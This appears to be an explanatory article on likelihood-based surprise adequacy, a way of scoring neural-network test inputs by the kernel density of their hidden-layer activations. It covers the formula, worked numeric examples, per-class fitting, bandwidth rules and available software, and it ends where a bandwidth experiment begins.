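# Likelihood-based surprise adequacy: scoring test inputs by the kernel density of hidden-layer activations

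## Why testers measure how unfamiliar an input is to a network

Software testers use likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) to measure how unusual a neural network's internal response to an input is, compared with its responses to its training data. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced the score. To compute it, the tester fits a probability density to the training responses, evaluates that density at the new input's response and takes the negative logarithm, so improbable responses get high scores. "Surprise" here means only low density and does not imply that the network expects anything.

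### Activations and the price of a label

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of many small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer's output mostly matches the right answers on a large set of examples. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes how the first few hidden layers of an image classifier pick out edges and colours, and the last few assemble noses, wheels and headlights.

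A tester can record the activations that an input produces in a chosen group of neurons as a vector with a fixed order, called the input's activation trace. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, compare these values to the state of an ordinary function while it runs. If a new input's trace lies far from every trace the training data produced, the network is computing something it did not compute in training, and there is less reason to trust its answer.

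Testers measure unfamiliarity instead of simply checking the network's answer because checking requires a label, the correct answer for that input, and labels usually come from people. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that detects malicious programs, where even a security professional has trouble deciding whether a file is malicious without running it. In work for the carmaker Hyundai, Kim and colleagues used a public price to estimate the cost of labelling road video, where a worker has to colour in every object in every frame. Google Cloud charged 0.87 dollars per segment per worker. With five to ten segments in a frame, three workers for reliability and 24 frames a second, one second of video costs roughly 300 to 600 dollars.

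Most of that money goes to labels that only confirm the network was right. In *AdaStop*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested one network on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it got 1,196 of them wrong. If a tester labelled every image, almost nine in ten labels would confirm a correct answer. Shen and colleagues reason that if a label costs c and finding a fault is worth v, the next label is worth buying only while its chance of revealing a fault exceeds c/v. At one dollar a label and twenty dollars a fault, the tester should stop once that chance drops below 5%. By labelling the most likely failures first, they found 79% of the faults with 23.5% of the labels. They based the order on the network's output probabilities, not LSA, but the result gives an idea of how much a good ordering helps. A score used to choose which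 inputs to label must be available before the labels are. LSA is, because all it needs from a new input is its activations.

### What counting neurons leaves out

Testers of ordinary software have long asked a related question, whether a set of tests exercises a program well enough. They call this test adequacy and usually measure it by coverage, the share of the program's statements, branches or paths that the tests execute. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers that try to apply this idea to neural networks.

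Code coverage does not carry over directly to neural networks, because a network's behaviour depends almost entirely on its weights rather than its code. In most of the systems they tried, Pei and colleagues found that one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a set threshold. Later criteria refined this measure. For k-multisection neuron coverage, testers divide the range of values that each neuron showed in training into k bands and count how many bands the tests reach.

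Kim and colleagues objected in 2018 that such counts describe a set of inputs but give very little information about any one of them. In k-multisection coverage with k at 1,000, a single input gives each neuron one value, which falls into one band, so nearly every input scores exactly 0.1%. An input that drives some neurons outside their training range scores lower, because those values fall in no band, even though a tester is looking for such strange inputs. The count also doesn't record how far outside the range the values fell. Plain neuron coverage does differ between inputs, but some inputs naturally activate more neurons than others, and it is unclear why that should make them better tests. In a longer version of the work, *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) add that nobody knows what an individual neuron does in a network of practical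 size, or therefore what covering one more neuron means.

Others doubted the counts even for whole test sets. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, point out that the practice rests on the unstated assumption that raising neuron coverage improves a test set. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make the network err, turn up everywhere in the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural inputs are very sparse there. If so, the faults that testers credited to high coverage were due more to the deliberate search for adversarial examples.

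Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), including two of LSA's inventors, have since defended counting in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They argue that a coverage figure must never fall when tests are added, must not depend on the order of the tests and must have a known maximum. Counts over fixed thresholds meet these requirements, but continuous measures often do not. For example, if two tests give a neuron the activations +10 and −10, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 100. Adding two more tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still contains the original tests.

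Both LSA and the measure they were criticising need covariance, which extends variance to pairs of neurons. The covariance of two neurons is the product of their activations' deviations from their respective means, averaged over all inputs. It is positive when the two activations tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. For a trace of d neurons, the covariance matrix is the d-by-d table with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else.

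LSA avoids the trouble with falling coverage because it scores one input at a time. To measure a whole test set, however, Kim, Feldt and Yoo went back to counting. They divided the range of scores into equal buckets and reported the share of buckets that contained at least one of the set's inputs, which they called surprise coverage.

### From a histogram to a surprise score

A graded score requires measuring how common a trace is in the training data. For example, suppose five training pictures gave a single neuron the activations 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 6.0.

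The simplest estimate of density is a histogram. It divides the number line into bins, here one unit wide and starting at the whole numbers, and each of the five activations adds a block of area one fifth to the bin it falls in. Two blocks fall between 1 and 2, two between 2 and 3, and one between 6 and 7. The height of the stack in each bin is the estimated density there. This estimate depends on where the bins start. At 1.4 it is 0.4, but shifting the bins half a unit to the left lowers it to 0.2. A histogram also gives zero density to every empty bin, so it doesn't distinguish a value in the gap at 4 from one far out at 9.

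A kernel density estimate (KDE) does not use bins. *A Review of Kernel Density Estimation with Applications to Econometrics* (2012) traces the method to Rosenblatt in 1956 and Parzen in 1962. Instead of adding a block to a bin for each activation, a KDE centres a smooth bump, called the kernel, on the activation itself. The density at any point is the average height of the bumps there. LSA uses the bell-shaped Gaussian kernel, whose width is called the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the four bumps on the left merge into one broad peak, the density falls almost to zero around 4, and a small separate peak appears at 6. Beyond that peak, the density approaches zero but never reaches it.

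| New activation | Histogram | Kernel density | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.385 | 0.95 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 0.0019 | 6.3 |
| 9.0 | 0 | 0.0000000024 | 19.8 |

The last column is a simple version of LSA. The minus sign gives rare values high scores, and the logarithm spreads out the small densities, where the interesting inputs are. The density at 4 is almost 800,000 times the density at 9, yet both would look like zero on an ordinary plot. After the logarithm, each halving of the density adds about 0.69 to the score, so the two values are easy to tell apart. A tester who only wants a ranking doesn't need the logarithm and could sort the inputs by raw density, lowest first. The logarithm matters for setting thresholds and dividing the scores into buckets. A density is not a probability and can exceed 1, which makes the score negative.

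Real traces contain many numbers, one per neuron, so the bumps have that many dimensions. The principle stays the same, but much of the difficulty with LSA comes from the extra dimensions.

### From detecting attacks to scoring tests

Kernel densities of activations were first used to defend against adversarial examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) tried to detect these examples without knowing which attack had produced them. They assumed that natural images of one class fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images. If an attacker slightly alters a picture of a 3 until the network classifies it as an 8, the picture is still not a real 8, so it should have left the region of the 3s without properly entering the region of the 8s. They expected these regions to have a simpler shape in the last hidden layer than among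 raw pixels, so they estimated the density there, using the training images of the class the network predicted. They flagged an image when the negative logarithm of its density passed a threshold.

As Feinman and colleagues expected, altering an image to fool the network usually lowered its density. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the density fell for 90.5% to 98.5% of images, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10 the range was wider, from 70.1% to 98.8%. They also compared each adversarial image with a copy carrying an equal amount of random noise. The adversarial image usually had the lower density, so the size of the change alone does not explain the drop.

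The detector combined the density with a second signal, how much the network's output varies when random neurons are switched off. The detector included this signal because density helps little when an adversarial image ends up very close to genuine images of the wrong class. The combination reached a ROC-AUC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and beat either signal alone. ROC-AUC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly drawn unusual input above a randomly drawn ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A re-test in the same year, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), found that the density detector caught a strong attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

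Kim, Feldt and Yoo describe LSA as an extension of this work. The main change is the purpose of the score. Feinman and colleagues wanted to decide whether an input had been tampered with, whereas a tester wants to place every input on a scale, including inputs that nobody has tampered with. Some of those are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Others are corrupted inputs, meaning ordinary inputs degraded by blur, noise, rotation or a change of light. Pei and colleagues, for example, show a driving network that steers correctly on one image of a road but into the guardrail on a slightly darker version of it. LSA also applies to networks that have no classes, such as one that outputs a steering angle.

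The score was introduced with the claim that a good test input is "sufficiently but not overtly surprising compared to training data". Kim and colleagues explain in the 2023 version that the network will handle very familiar inputs without trouble, so testing on them finds nothing, and that extremely unfamiliar inputs are unlikely to occur in use. For example, a photograph of a traffic sign would score high on a classifier of animals, but testers would learn little from the result.

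Experiments can check the first half of the claim by testing whether high scores coincide with errors. The second half is harder to check because the score doesn't mark the point where surprise stops being useful. In 2018 the inventors chose the upper limits for surprise coverage by hand, and these ranged from 5 to 2,000 across their four networks, which gives a tester with a new network no guidance. A high score also doesn't always mean a visibly strange picture. In the 2023 study, some road images with little distortion scored high, apparently because they had a brownish tinge that was rare in the training data. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, left open whether surprise can trace the boundaries of a network's behaviour at all.

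Researchers who test LSA also test two related scores. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), from the same 2018 paper, finds the training trace of the predicted class that is nearest to the input's trace, then divides the distance between them by the distance from that training trace to its nearest neighbour in any other class. Kim and colleagues introduced MDSA in the Hyundai study because LSA was too slow there. It is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean training trace to the input's trace, which is the distance after rescaling the data so that their covariance matrix becomes the identity. *MetaSel* (2025), on selecting tests for fine-tuned networks, still includes all three scores in its experiments. In *ADEPT*, Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) build LSA and DSA into a common toolkit for testers who have large pools of inputs and small budgets for labels.

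## How the score is computed, step by step

To compute LSA, a tester needs the trained network, its training inputs and some new inputs. Neither set of inputs needs labels. Most of the computation happens once per network, when the tester runs the training set through it, stores the activation traces and fits the densities. After that, the tester runs each new input through the network once and compares the result with the stored traces. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, rewrote the inventors' program around this division. Their "prep" function does the one-off work, and their "calc" function scores new inputs. Retraining the network changes its weights, so the stored traces no longer describe it and the tester has to run the preparation again.

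### From training data to stored traces

The tester first chooses a hidden layer. Kim and colleagues used one layer at a time because they found that a loss of arithmetic precision made LSA infeasible to compute from a trace of every neuron in the network. The software then runs every training input through the network and records the layer's activations and the network's predicted class.

In some layers each neuron produces one number per input, and those numbers are the trace. Convolutional layers, the usual kind in image networks, produce far more numbers because they slide small filters over the image and record each filter's response at every position. The responses of one filter form a grid called a feature map, or channel, and a layer can have dozens of them. For a 28-by-28-pixel MNIST digit, a single map holds up to 784 numbers.

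The trace becomes much shorter if the software reduces each map to one number, for example by averaging over all positions. Kim and colleagues do not describe this step in the 2018 paper, but their neuron counts imply it. They count 320 neurons in their whole five-layer MNIST network, and a single map can hold more values than that. By comparison, Weiss and Tonella used traces of 1,600 activations on the same digits in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022). Averaging removes information about where in the picture a feature appeared, so the score cannot reflect it. If a filter responds strongly in the top left corner of one picture and equally strongly in the bottom right of another, the two averages are the same.

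Next, the software drops every neuron whose variance over the training data falls below a threshold, which Kim and colleagues set at 0.00001 by default. A neuron that outputs almost the same number for every training input adds little information and can make the fit fail. The software must drop the same neurons from every new trace so that its entries match those of the training traces. Weiss and Tonella also let the tester set the trace length directly by keeping a fixed number or share of the most variable neurons.

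For a classifier, the software then groups the training traces by predicted class. If the network mistakes a training image of a 3 for an 8, that trace goes with the 8s. The software fits a separate KDE to each group by storing the traces, computing their covariance matrix and deriving the bandwidth from it. This is simpler than training a network because it requires no optimization.

### The density formula

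Write a(x) for the trace of a new input x, and a(x₁) to a(xₙ) for the n training traces of its predicted class, each with d neurons. The estimated density is the average of n kernels:

f(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ K_H( a(x) − a(xᵢ) )

The Gaussian kernel, applied to a difference u between two traces, is:

K_H(u) = (2π)^(−d/2) · |H|^(−1/2) · exp( −½ · uᵀ H⁻¹ u )

The score is then:

LSA(x) = −ln f(x)

The bandwidth matrix H sets how wide each bump is in every direction. The term uᵀH⁻¹u is a squared Mahalanobis distance with H as the covariance matrix, and the bump gets lower as this distance grows. The determinant |H| grows with the volume over which the bump spreads. The factors in front of the exponential keep the total volume under each bump at 1, so wider bumps have lower peaks. With one neuron, H is the square of the bandwidth.

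Kim and colleagues do not specify H in their formula, but they set it using Scott's rule. In the Python library SciPy, the density estimator *gaussian_kde* applies Scott's rule by setting H to the covariance matrix of the data multiplied by n^(−2/(d+4)). Each kernel therefore spreads in the same proportions as the full set of traces, but less widely.

Putting the kernel into the score and taking the logarithm gives a more revealing form, where qᵢ stands for the squared distance from the new trace to the i-th training trace:

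LSA(x) = ln n + (d/2) · ln 2π + ½ · ln|H| − ln Σᵢ exp(−qᵢ/2)

Only the last term depends on the new input. The other three form a constant for each class, which the software can compute when it fits the density. The program that Kern (2004) wrote and contributed to SciPy now computes the Cholesky factor of the covariance matrix once per fit and uses it for both the determinant and the distances.

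Working with logarithms also avoids a numerical trap. The standard number format on computers cannot hold a positive number below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴ and rounds anything much smaller to zero. A program that computed the density first and took its logarithm afterwards would therefore return infinity for every score above roughly 745. Scores do get that high: in 2023 Kim and colleagues set the top of the range for one network at 3,200. The usual remedy is to take the smallest squared distance, q_min, out of the sum:

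−ln Σᵢ exp(−qᵢ/2) = q_min/2 − ln Σᵢ exp( −(qᵢ − q_min)/2 )

The largest term in the new sum is exactly 1, so the sum can't vanish. It is at most n, so its logarithm lies between 0 and ln n, which is about 8.5 for a class with 5,000 training traces. The distance to the nearest training trace therefore determines the score to within 8.5. Apart from their effect on H, the other 4,999 traces can only move the score within that range. If a network's scores vary by hundreds or thousands, LSA is close to a nearest-neighbour distance.

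### A worked example with one neuron

Suppose a layer has one neuron, and the five training inputs that the network assigned to some class produced activations of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. Their mean is 1.4. SciPy divides the summed squared deviations by n − 1 instead of n, a standard correction for small samples, so the variance is 0.40/4 = 0.10. The standard deviation is √0.10 = 0.316. Scott's rule multiplies this by 5^(−1/5), or 0.725, which gives a bandwidth of 0.229.

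A new input gives a value of 1.5. There, the bumps centred on 1.4 and 1.6 are each 1.58 high, those on 1.2 and 1.8 are each 0.74 high, and the one on 1.0 is 0.16 high. The density is the average of these heights, 0.961, and the score is its negative logarithm, 0.04. An input at 3.0 has a density of only 0.00000039 and a score of 14.75. The bump on 1.8, the nearest training value, contributes 99% of that density.

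| New activation | Density | LSA | LSA with all activations divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.976 | 0.02 | −2.28 |
| 1.5 | 0.961 | 0.04 | −2.26 |
| 2.2 | 0.088 | 2.43 | 0.13 |
| 3.0 | 0.00000039 | 14.75 | 12.45 |

The last column shows the same calculation with every activation, training and new, divided by ten. The bumps become ten times narrower and ten times taller, so every density rises tenfold and every score falls by ln 10, or 2.30, even though the inputs are as unusual as before. With d neurons, the drop is 2.30 times d, or 230 for a trace of 100 neurons.

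This can happen without any change in what the network does. Many networks use an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. In such a network, dividing a layer's incoming weights and biases by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten would leave every output the same, but would lower each LSA score from that layer by 2.30 per neuron.

An LSA score therefore has no absolute scale, and zero has no special meaning. A tester can interpret a score only by comparing it with other inputs' scores on the same network, layer and fit. When Kim and colleagues measured surprise coverage in 2018, their buckets started at zero, so an input with a negative score fell into none of them. In the 2023 version they added a lower limit, set at −180 for their MNIST network and −200 for CIFAR-10. For Chauffeur, a network that steers a car, they counted scores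 from 0 to 5 in 2018 and from −70 to 0 in 2023, although they name the same layer both times.

Ordinary inputs that the tester kept out of the fit give a fairer comparison than the training inputs, which score too low because the density estimate includes a kernel centred on each training trace. In the example, the training value 1.8 scores 0.39, but it scores 0.99 if the tester refits the density to the other four values and treats 1.8 as a new input.

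### One density for each class

Kim and colleagues argue for fitting each class separately because an input can be surprising for its class even if it is unsurprising against the whole training set. There is also a statistical reason for separate fits. According to SciPy's documentation, the estimator works best on data with a single peak and tends to oversmooth data with several. Training traces from ten classes are likely to form at least ten clusters.

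Suppose the five training values above are 3s and we add five 8s at 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8. A single density fitted to all ten values takes its bandwidth from their overall spread, which mostly reflects the gap between the classes. The bandwidth triples to 0.69, and the bumps merge. An input at 2.4, midway between the classes, then scores 1.52, barely higher than the 1.30 for an input at 1.4, the centre of the 3s. With a separate density for the 3s, the input at 2.4 scores 4.41 and the one at 1.4 scores 0.02.

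A new input has no label yet, so the software can only use the density of the class that the network predicts. If the prediction is wrong, the software compares the trace with the wrong class, which is a large part of the reason to expect high scores on errors. Suppose the network mistakes a picture of a 3 for an 8. If the neuron's activation is 2.5, the picture scores 3.33 against the 8s, well above the 0.04 of a typical 8. But if the activation is 3.5, the picture also scores 0.04, and LSA misses the mistake. LSA can catch an error only if the trace is unusual for the predicted class. Feinman and colleagues' attack detector had the same weakness.

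Splitting by class makes scores harder to compare between classes, because the constant in the score contains ½ ln|H|, and |H| depends on how widely the class's traces spread. For example, another class might have training activations of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, ten times as spread out as the 3s. An input at 15 sits in the same relative position as 1.5 among the 3s, but it scores 2.34 instead of 0.04. An input among the 3s would have to reach about 2.19, well beyond every training value, to score that high, so in a single ranking, an ordinary member of the wide class would tie with a clear outlier among the 3s.

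The offset grows with the number of neurons. If the traces of one class spread 10% more widely than those of another in each of 100 directions, the scores of inputs in equivalent positions differ by 100 × ln 1.1, or 9.5 points. That is more than the 8.5-point width of the band in the previous calculation.

The offset reflects a real difference in density, because a class that spreads over more space is thinner everywhere. It moves inputs from widely spread classes up the list, which helps a tester if the network makes more errors in those classes but otherwise just moves ordinary inputs up. In their 2018 accuracy experiments, Kim and colleagues ordered the test images of all ten classes in one list by LSA, so the order depended on both how untypical an image was for its class and how spread out that class was. A tester who wants to measure only how untypical an image is could replace each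 score with its rank among ordinary held-out inputs of the same predicted class. DSA and MDSA do not have this offset. DSA is a ratio of two distances, so a common scale cancels, and the Mahalanobis distance in MDSA already divides by the spread.

### Networks that output a number

Some networks perform regression, outputting a quantity instead of a class. Kim and colleagues tested two, Dave-2 and Chauffeur, that output a steering angle from a camera image. Because there are no classes to sort the training images by, the software fits one density to the whole training set, here 101,396 images, and scores every new image against it. Their released code has a single option that specifies whether the task is classification.

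The rest of the algorithm stays the same, but the score no longer uses the network's output. For a classifier, the prediction selects the density, so a wrong prediction can raise the score by itself. LSA for a steering network depends only on the recorded layer, so a bad angle coincides with a high score only if the image also produced unusual activations in that layer. Chauffeur also contains a component with loops that carries information from earlier frames. Kim and colleagues note that a tester can unroll such loops up to a fixed length to get a complete trace. For surprise coverage on Chauffeur, they recorded a convolutional layer.

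DSA needs classes, so it doesn't work here. Kim and colleagues add that plain distance to a training trace would not be a good substitute, since a trace can be far from one training trace and still have many others nearby. LSA handles that case because it sums the kernel contributions of all the nearby training traces.

A single density for all driving images brings back the oversmoothing problem, since sunny, shaded and night-time roads may well form separate clusters. Weiss and Tonella describe variants that find clusters automatically. One replaces the KDE with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a small number of bell-shaped clusters of different sizes and shapes. Another groups the traces with a standard clustering method and computes MDSA within each group. Weiss and Tonella treat the per-class fit as a special case of clustering, with the predicted class as the cluster.

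### The available programs

Kim and colleagues released their code with the 2018 paper. By default, it scores MNIST's test images and a set of adversarial examples, using the last hidden layer and a variance threshold of 0.00001. The paper's main MNIST result on accuracy used the layer before that, so a tester who wants to reproduce it has to change the setting. The program saves the traces to disk, and later runs can reuse them.

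The original program ran each input through the network twice, once for the prediction and once for the activations. Weiss and colleagues combined the two runs into one in their 2021 rewrite and replaced many of the loops with faster array operations. They tested the rewrite against the original and found the two functionally equivalent. The method's inventors now direct users of their own code to it.

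Weiss and Tonella followed it with dnn-tip, a Python package for prioritizing test inputs. Its basic LSA function takes only the training activations and fits one density to all of them. Fitting a density per class requires a separate wrapper, which dnn-tip's *Surprise Adequacy* page recommends for classification. Without the wrapper, the tester gets the pooled density, with the blurring shown above.

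The package also returns a score of 0 when the density estimate fails, which Weiss and Tonella report is very rare. LSA has no fixed zero point, so how surprising a 0 looks depends on how ordinary inputs score on that network. If they score around −100, a failed input would appear highly surprising, and if they score around 500, it would appear to be the most familiar input. Testers should handle exact zeros separately.

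These programs use a general statistics library to compute the density, and the literature is confusing about which one. Weiss and Tonella write that all the public surprise adequacy code they know of uses scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, but their footnote links to SciPy's gaussian_kde. The failures they describe, which come from an imprecise covariance matrix, also fit SciPy, where the kernel takes its shape from that matrix. A new version built on scikit-learn would give different scores from one built on SciPy for the same traces, because scikit-learn's density estimator uses one bandwidth for all directions.

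ADEPT, the 2026 toolkit from Kao and colleagues, works with networks built in the Keras library. The tester supplies the network, the training and test data, and a settings file that can name the layer and the variance threshold. If the file names no layer, ADEPT selects one. ADEPT stores the training traces and labels them with the network, the dataset and the time of creation. On a later run it prompts the tester to choose whether to reuse them, which is safe only if nobody has retrained the network since. Kao and colleagues do not say which library they use to fit the densities, so a tester who wants to compare ADEPT's scores with those from an older program should first run both programs on the same traces.

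## Choosing the bandwidth

The only free parameter in the density formula is the bandwidth matrix H, which the tester chooses. In the 2023 version, Kim and colleagues say that H controls the estimate's bias (its systematic error) and variance (its sensitivity to which training inputs were available). They set H by Scott's rule throughout, and none of their eight research questions is about the effect of changing the bandwidth.

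### What goes wrong at each extreme

We can reuse the ten one-neuron activations from the example of the 3s and 8s, this time treating them all as one class, say 7s written with and without a crossbar. The plain 7s gave the five values from 1.0 to 1.8, and the crossed 7s gave the five from 3.0 to 3.8. The table shows how four new activations score at four bandwidths.

| Bandwidth | 1.4 (equal to a training value) | 1.5 (among the plain 7s) | 2.4 (in the gap) | 5.0 (outside) |
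|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.69 | 11.1 | 449 | 1,799 |
| 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 2.78 | 8.63 |
| 0.69 (Scott's rule) | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.52 | 3.61 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.38 |

At a bandwidth of 0.02, the bumps are too narrow to overlap. An input at 1.5 is in the middle of the plain 7s but scores almost 12 points more than one at 1.4, only because no training input produced exactly 1.5. At a bandwidth of 2, the two groups blur into one, and an input in the empty gap between them gets the lowest score of the four. A bandwidth of 0.33 clearly separates the gap from the ordinary values, but the bandwidth from Scott's rule does not.

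At either extreme of bandwidth, LSA reduces to a simpler score. With a very narrow kernel, LSA ranks the inputs of a class by their distance to the nearest training trace. With a very wide one, each exponential exp(−q/2) is close to 1 − q/2, so the score depends only on the average squared distance to the training traces. That average equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant. If H is proportional to the covariance matrix, LSA then ranks the inputs of a class exactly as MDSA does. The scores in the bottom row of the table already follow this order, rising with distance from the mean of 2.4.

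A very narrow bandwidth can also rank inputs wrongly. For example, with training activations of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 6.0 and a bandwidth of 0.05, an input at 6.1 scores 1.5 and an input at 1.75 scores 11.3. The input near a single outlying training value therefore looks far more familiar than the one in the middle of the other four. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the scores are 1.9 and 1.0, which correctly ranks the input at 6.1 as more surprising. If the training set contained a few corrupted pictures, a very narrow kernel would give low surprise scores to new inputs that resemble them.

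### One width for every direction, or the shape of the data

With many neurons, H sets a width in every direction. The simplest option is a single number h for all of them, so that H is h² times the identity matrix and the bumps are round. Feinman and colleagues did this in their attack detector. They write that one may typically choose the value that maximizes the log-likelihood of the training data, and that too small a value gives a "spiky" estimate with too many gaps. Their released code, *detecting adversarial samples*, contains the values they settled on by cross-validation, a procedure that fits the density to part of the data and checks it on the rest:

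| Dataset | Bandwidth |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.26 |
| SVHN | 1.00 |

All ten classes in a dataset share one bandwidth. The values given here are for the kernel used in the code. The paper's formula omits the usual ½ in the exponent, so the same MNIST kernel would have a bandwidth of 1.70 there.

These values are a poor guide to the right bandwidth for any other network. Rescaling a layer's activations would change the right bandwidth by the same factor, even if the network's outputs stayed the same. The code prints a warning that anyone who changes the network has to tune the bandwidth again. A single width also gives more weight to neurons with large activations. If one neuron has a standard deviation of 10 and another has 0.1, then with h = 1 a deviation of one standard deviation in the first adds 100 to the squared distance, while a deviation of five standard deviations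 in the second adds only 0.25.

LSA avoids both problems because its bandwidth matrix, H = s²Σ, rescales with the activations. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the class's training traces and s is the Scott factor, n^(−1/(d+4)). The drawback is that the program has to invert Σ, which a round kernel doesn't require.

The factor s still affects the ranking across classes. Halving it multiplies every squared distance by four but doesn't change the offset between classes. A single ranking of all inputs therefore depends mostly on how far each trace lies from the training traces when s is small, and more on how widely each class spreads when s is large.

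### Where the rules of thumb come from

Bandwidth selection usually aims to minimize the mean integrated squared error, which is the squared difference between the estimated and true density, integrated over all points and averaged over possible samples (*Entropic Analysis of Time Series through Kernel Density Estimation*, 2025). Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, summarize how this goal leads to the exponent in Scott's rule. A wide kernel flattens peaks and fills valleys, which creates a bias whose square grows as h⁴. With a narrow kernel, few training points contribute to the estimate at any location, so the variance grows as 1/(n·h^d). The sum of the squared bias and the variance is smallest when h is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)).

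The constant in front depends on how sharply the true density curves, which is unknown. Rules of thumb therefore assume that the data are normal, following a single bell curve. The constant is then (4/(d+2))^(1/(d+4)), which SciPy's version of Silverman's rule uses. Scott's rule sets the constant to 1. The two bandwidths differ by less than 8% for any number of neurons.

Assuming a bell curve and minimizing squared error both serve a tester poorly. Many networks replace negative activations with zero, so a neuron's values can pile up at zero with a long tail on one side, nothing like a bell curve. Squared error also gives little weight to the tails, where the interesting inputs are. On a standard normal curve, an estimate that is 10% off at the peak has about 700 times the squared error of one that is a thousand times too high at five standard deviations. Yet the error at the peak changes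 LSA by only 0.1, while the error in the tail changes it by 6.9.

The better-known form of Silverman's rule is for one dimension and includes a guard against outliers. *Construction Safety Risk Modeling and Simulation* (2016) gives it as:

h = 0.9 · min( σ, (Q₃ − Q₁)/1.34 ) · n^(−1/5)

Here σ is the standard deviation, and Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. One extreme value can inflate σ but barely moves the quartiles. SciPy's version for several dimensions omits this protection against extreme values.

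Cross-validated likelihood makes no assumption about the shape of the density. In leave-one-out, its most thorough form, the tester scores each training trace against a density fitted to all the others and picks the bandwidth with the highest average log-density. In effect, this is the bandwidth that gives ordinary unseen inputs the lowest average LSA. If the fit included the trace being scored, the best bandwidth would be zero. *Adaptive DOA Estimation With KL-Based Kernel Bandwidth Adaptation Under Impulsive Noise* (2026), a signal-processing paper, uses the same technique to adjust a kernel's width as new data arrive, with a floor that keeps the width above zero.

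The rules can disagree badly, as they do on the two small samples used above:

| Rule | Two groups of five | Four values together and one at 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scott | 0.69 | 1.44 |
| Silverman, SciPy's version | 0.73 | 1.52 |
| Silverman, with the outlier guard | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Leave-one-out likelihood | 0.33 | 2.1 |

Leave-one-out likelihood handles the two groups best because it doesn't treat the gap between them as part of the spread. On the other sample, it gives the widest kernel. When the value at 6.0 is left out, the kernels on the other four values must be wide enough to reach it, or the log-density there becomes very negative. A single outlier has less influence among 5,000 training traces than among five, but the logarithm puts no limit on its effect. The method also uses no unusual test inputs, so it doesn't measure how well a bandwidth ranks them.

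### Longer traces get wider kernels

Scott's rule widens the kernel relative to the data as the number of neurons grows. The factors below are multiples of the class's spread.

| Neurons (d) | Scott factor, n = 5,000 | Scott factor, n = 50,000 | Silverman factor in SciPy, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

With one neuron, each of the 5,000 kernels covers a small part of the class's range, so the estimate can follow peaks and gaps, but with 128 neurons, each kernel is almost as wide in every direction as the class's cloud of traces. Ten times as many training inputs would make these wide kernels less than 2% narrower, and a bandwidth factor of 0.5 would require about 5 × 10³⁹ training inputs.

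The table also means that a tester can change the bandwidth unintentionally. Raising the variance threshold drops neurons, which lowers d and narrows the kernels relative to the data. If the scores then get better or worse, the narrower kernels may be part of the reason.

Biroli and Mézard question the use of squared error in this range. They find that when n and d grow together, rare samples can dominate the average squared error, so minimizing it can mislead. They recommend minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, which compares log-densities and so amounts to the likelihood criterion above. For normal data with equal variance in all directions, their formulas give a best width of about 1.1 times the data's spread for 5,000 traces of 128 neurons, somewhat wider than Scott's 0.94.

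The difference has little practical effect in that idealized case. By the same formulas, an ordinary unseen trace scores about 4 points lower on average at the better width, out of roughly 200. Both widths are also below about 1.58, the threshold under which a few of the nearest training traces supply most of the density, so the order of inputs within a class should barely change. However, real activations are not spherical normal data, and the formulas don't give the best width for them.

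### The bandwidth experiment on MNIST

Weiss and colleagues tested whether a different bandwidth would make LSA more consistent. They had noticed that its success at detecting altered digits varied between networks that differed only in the randomness of training. For several bandwidths, they computed LSA on 100 retrained MNIST networks and measured how well it distinguished ordinary test digits from adversarial ones.

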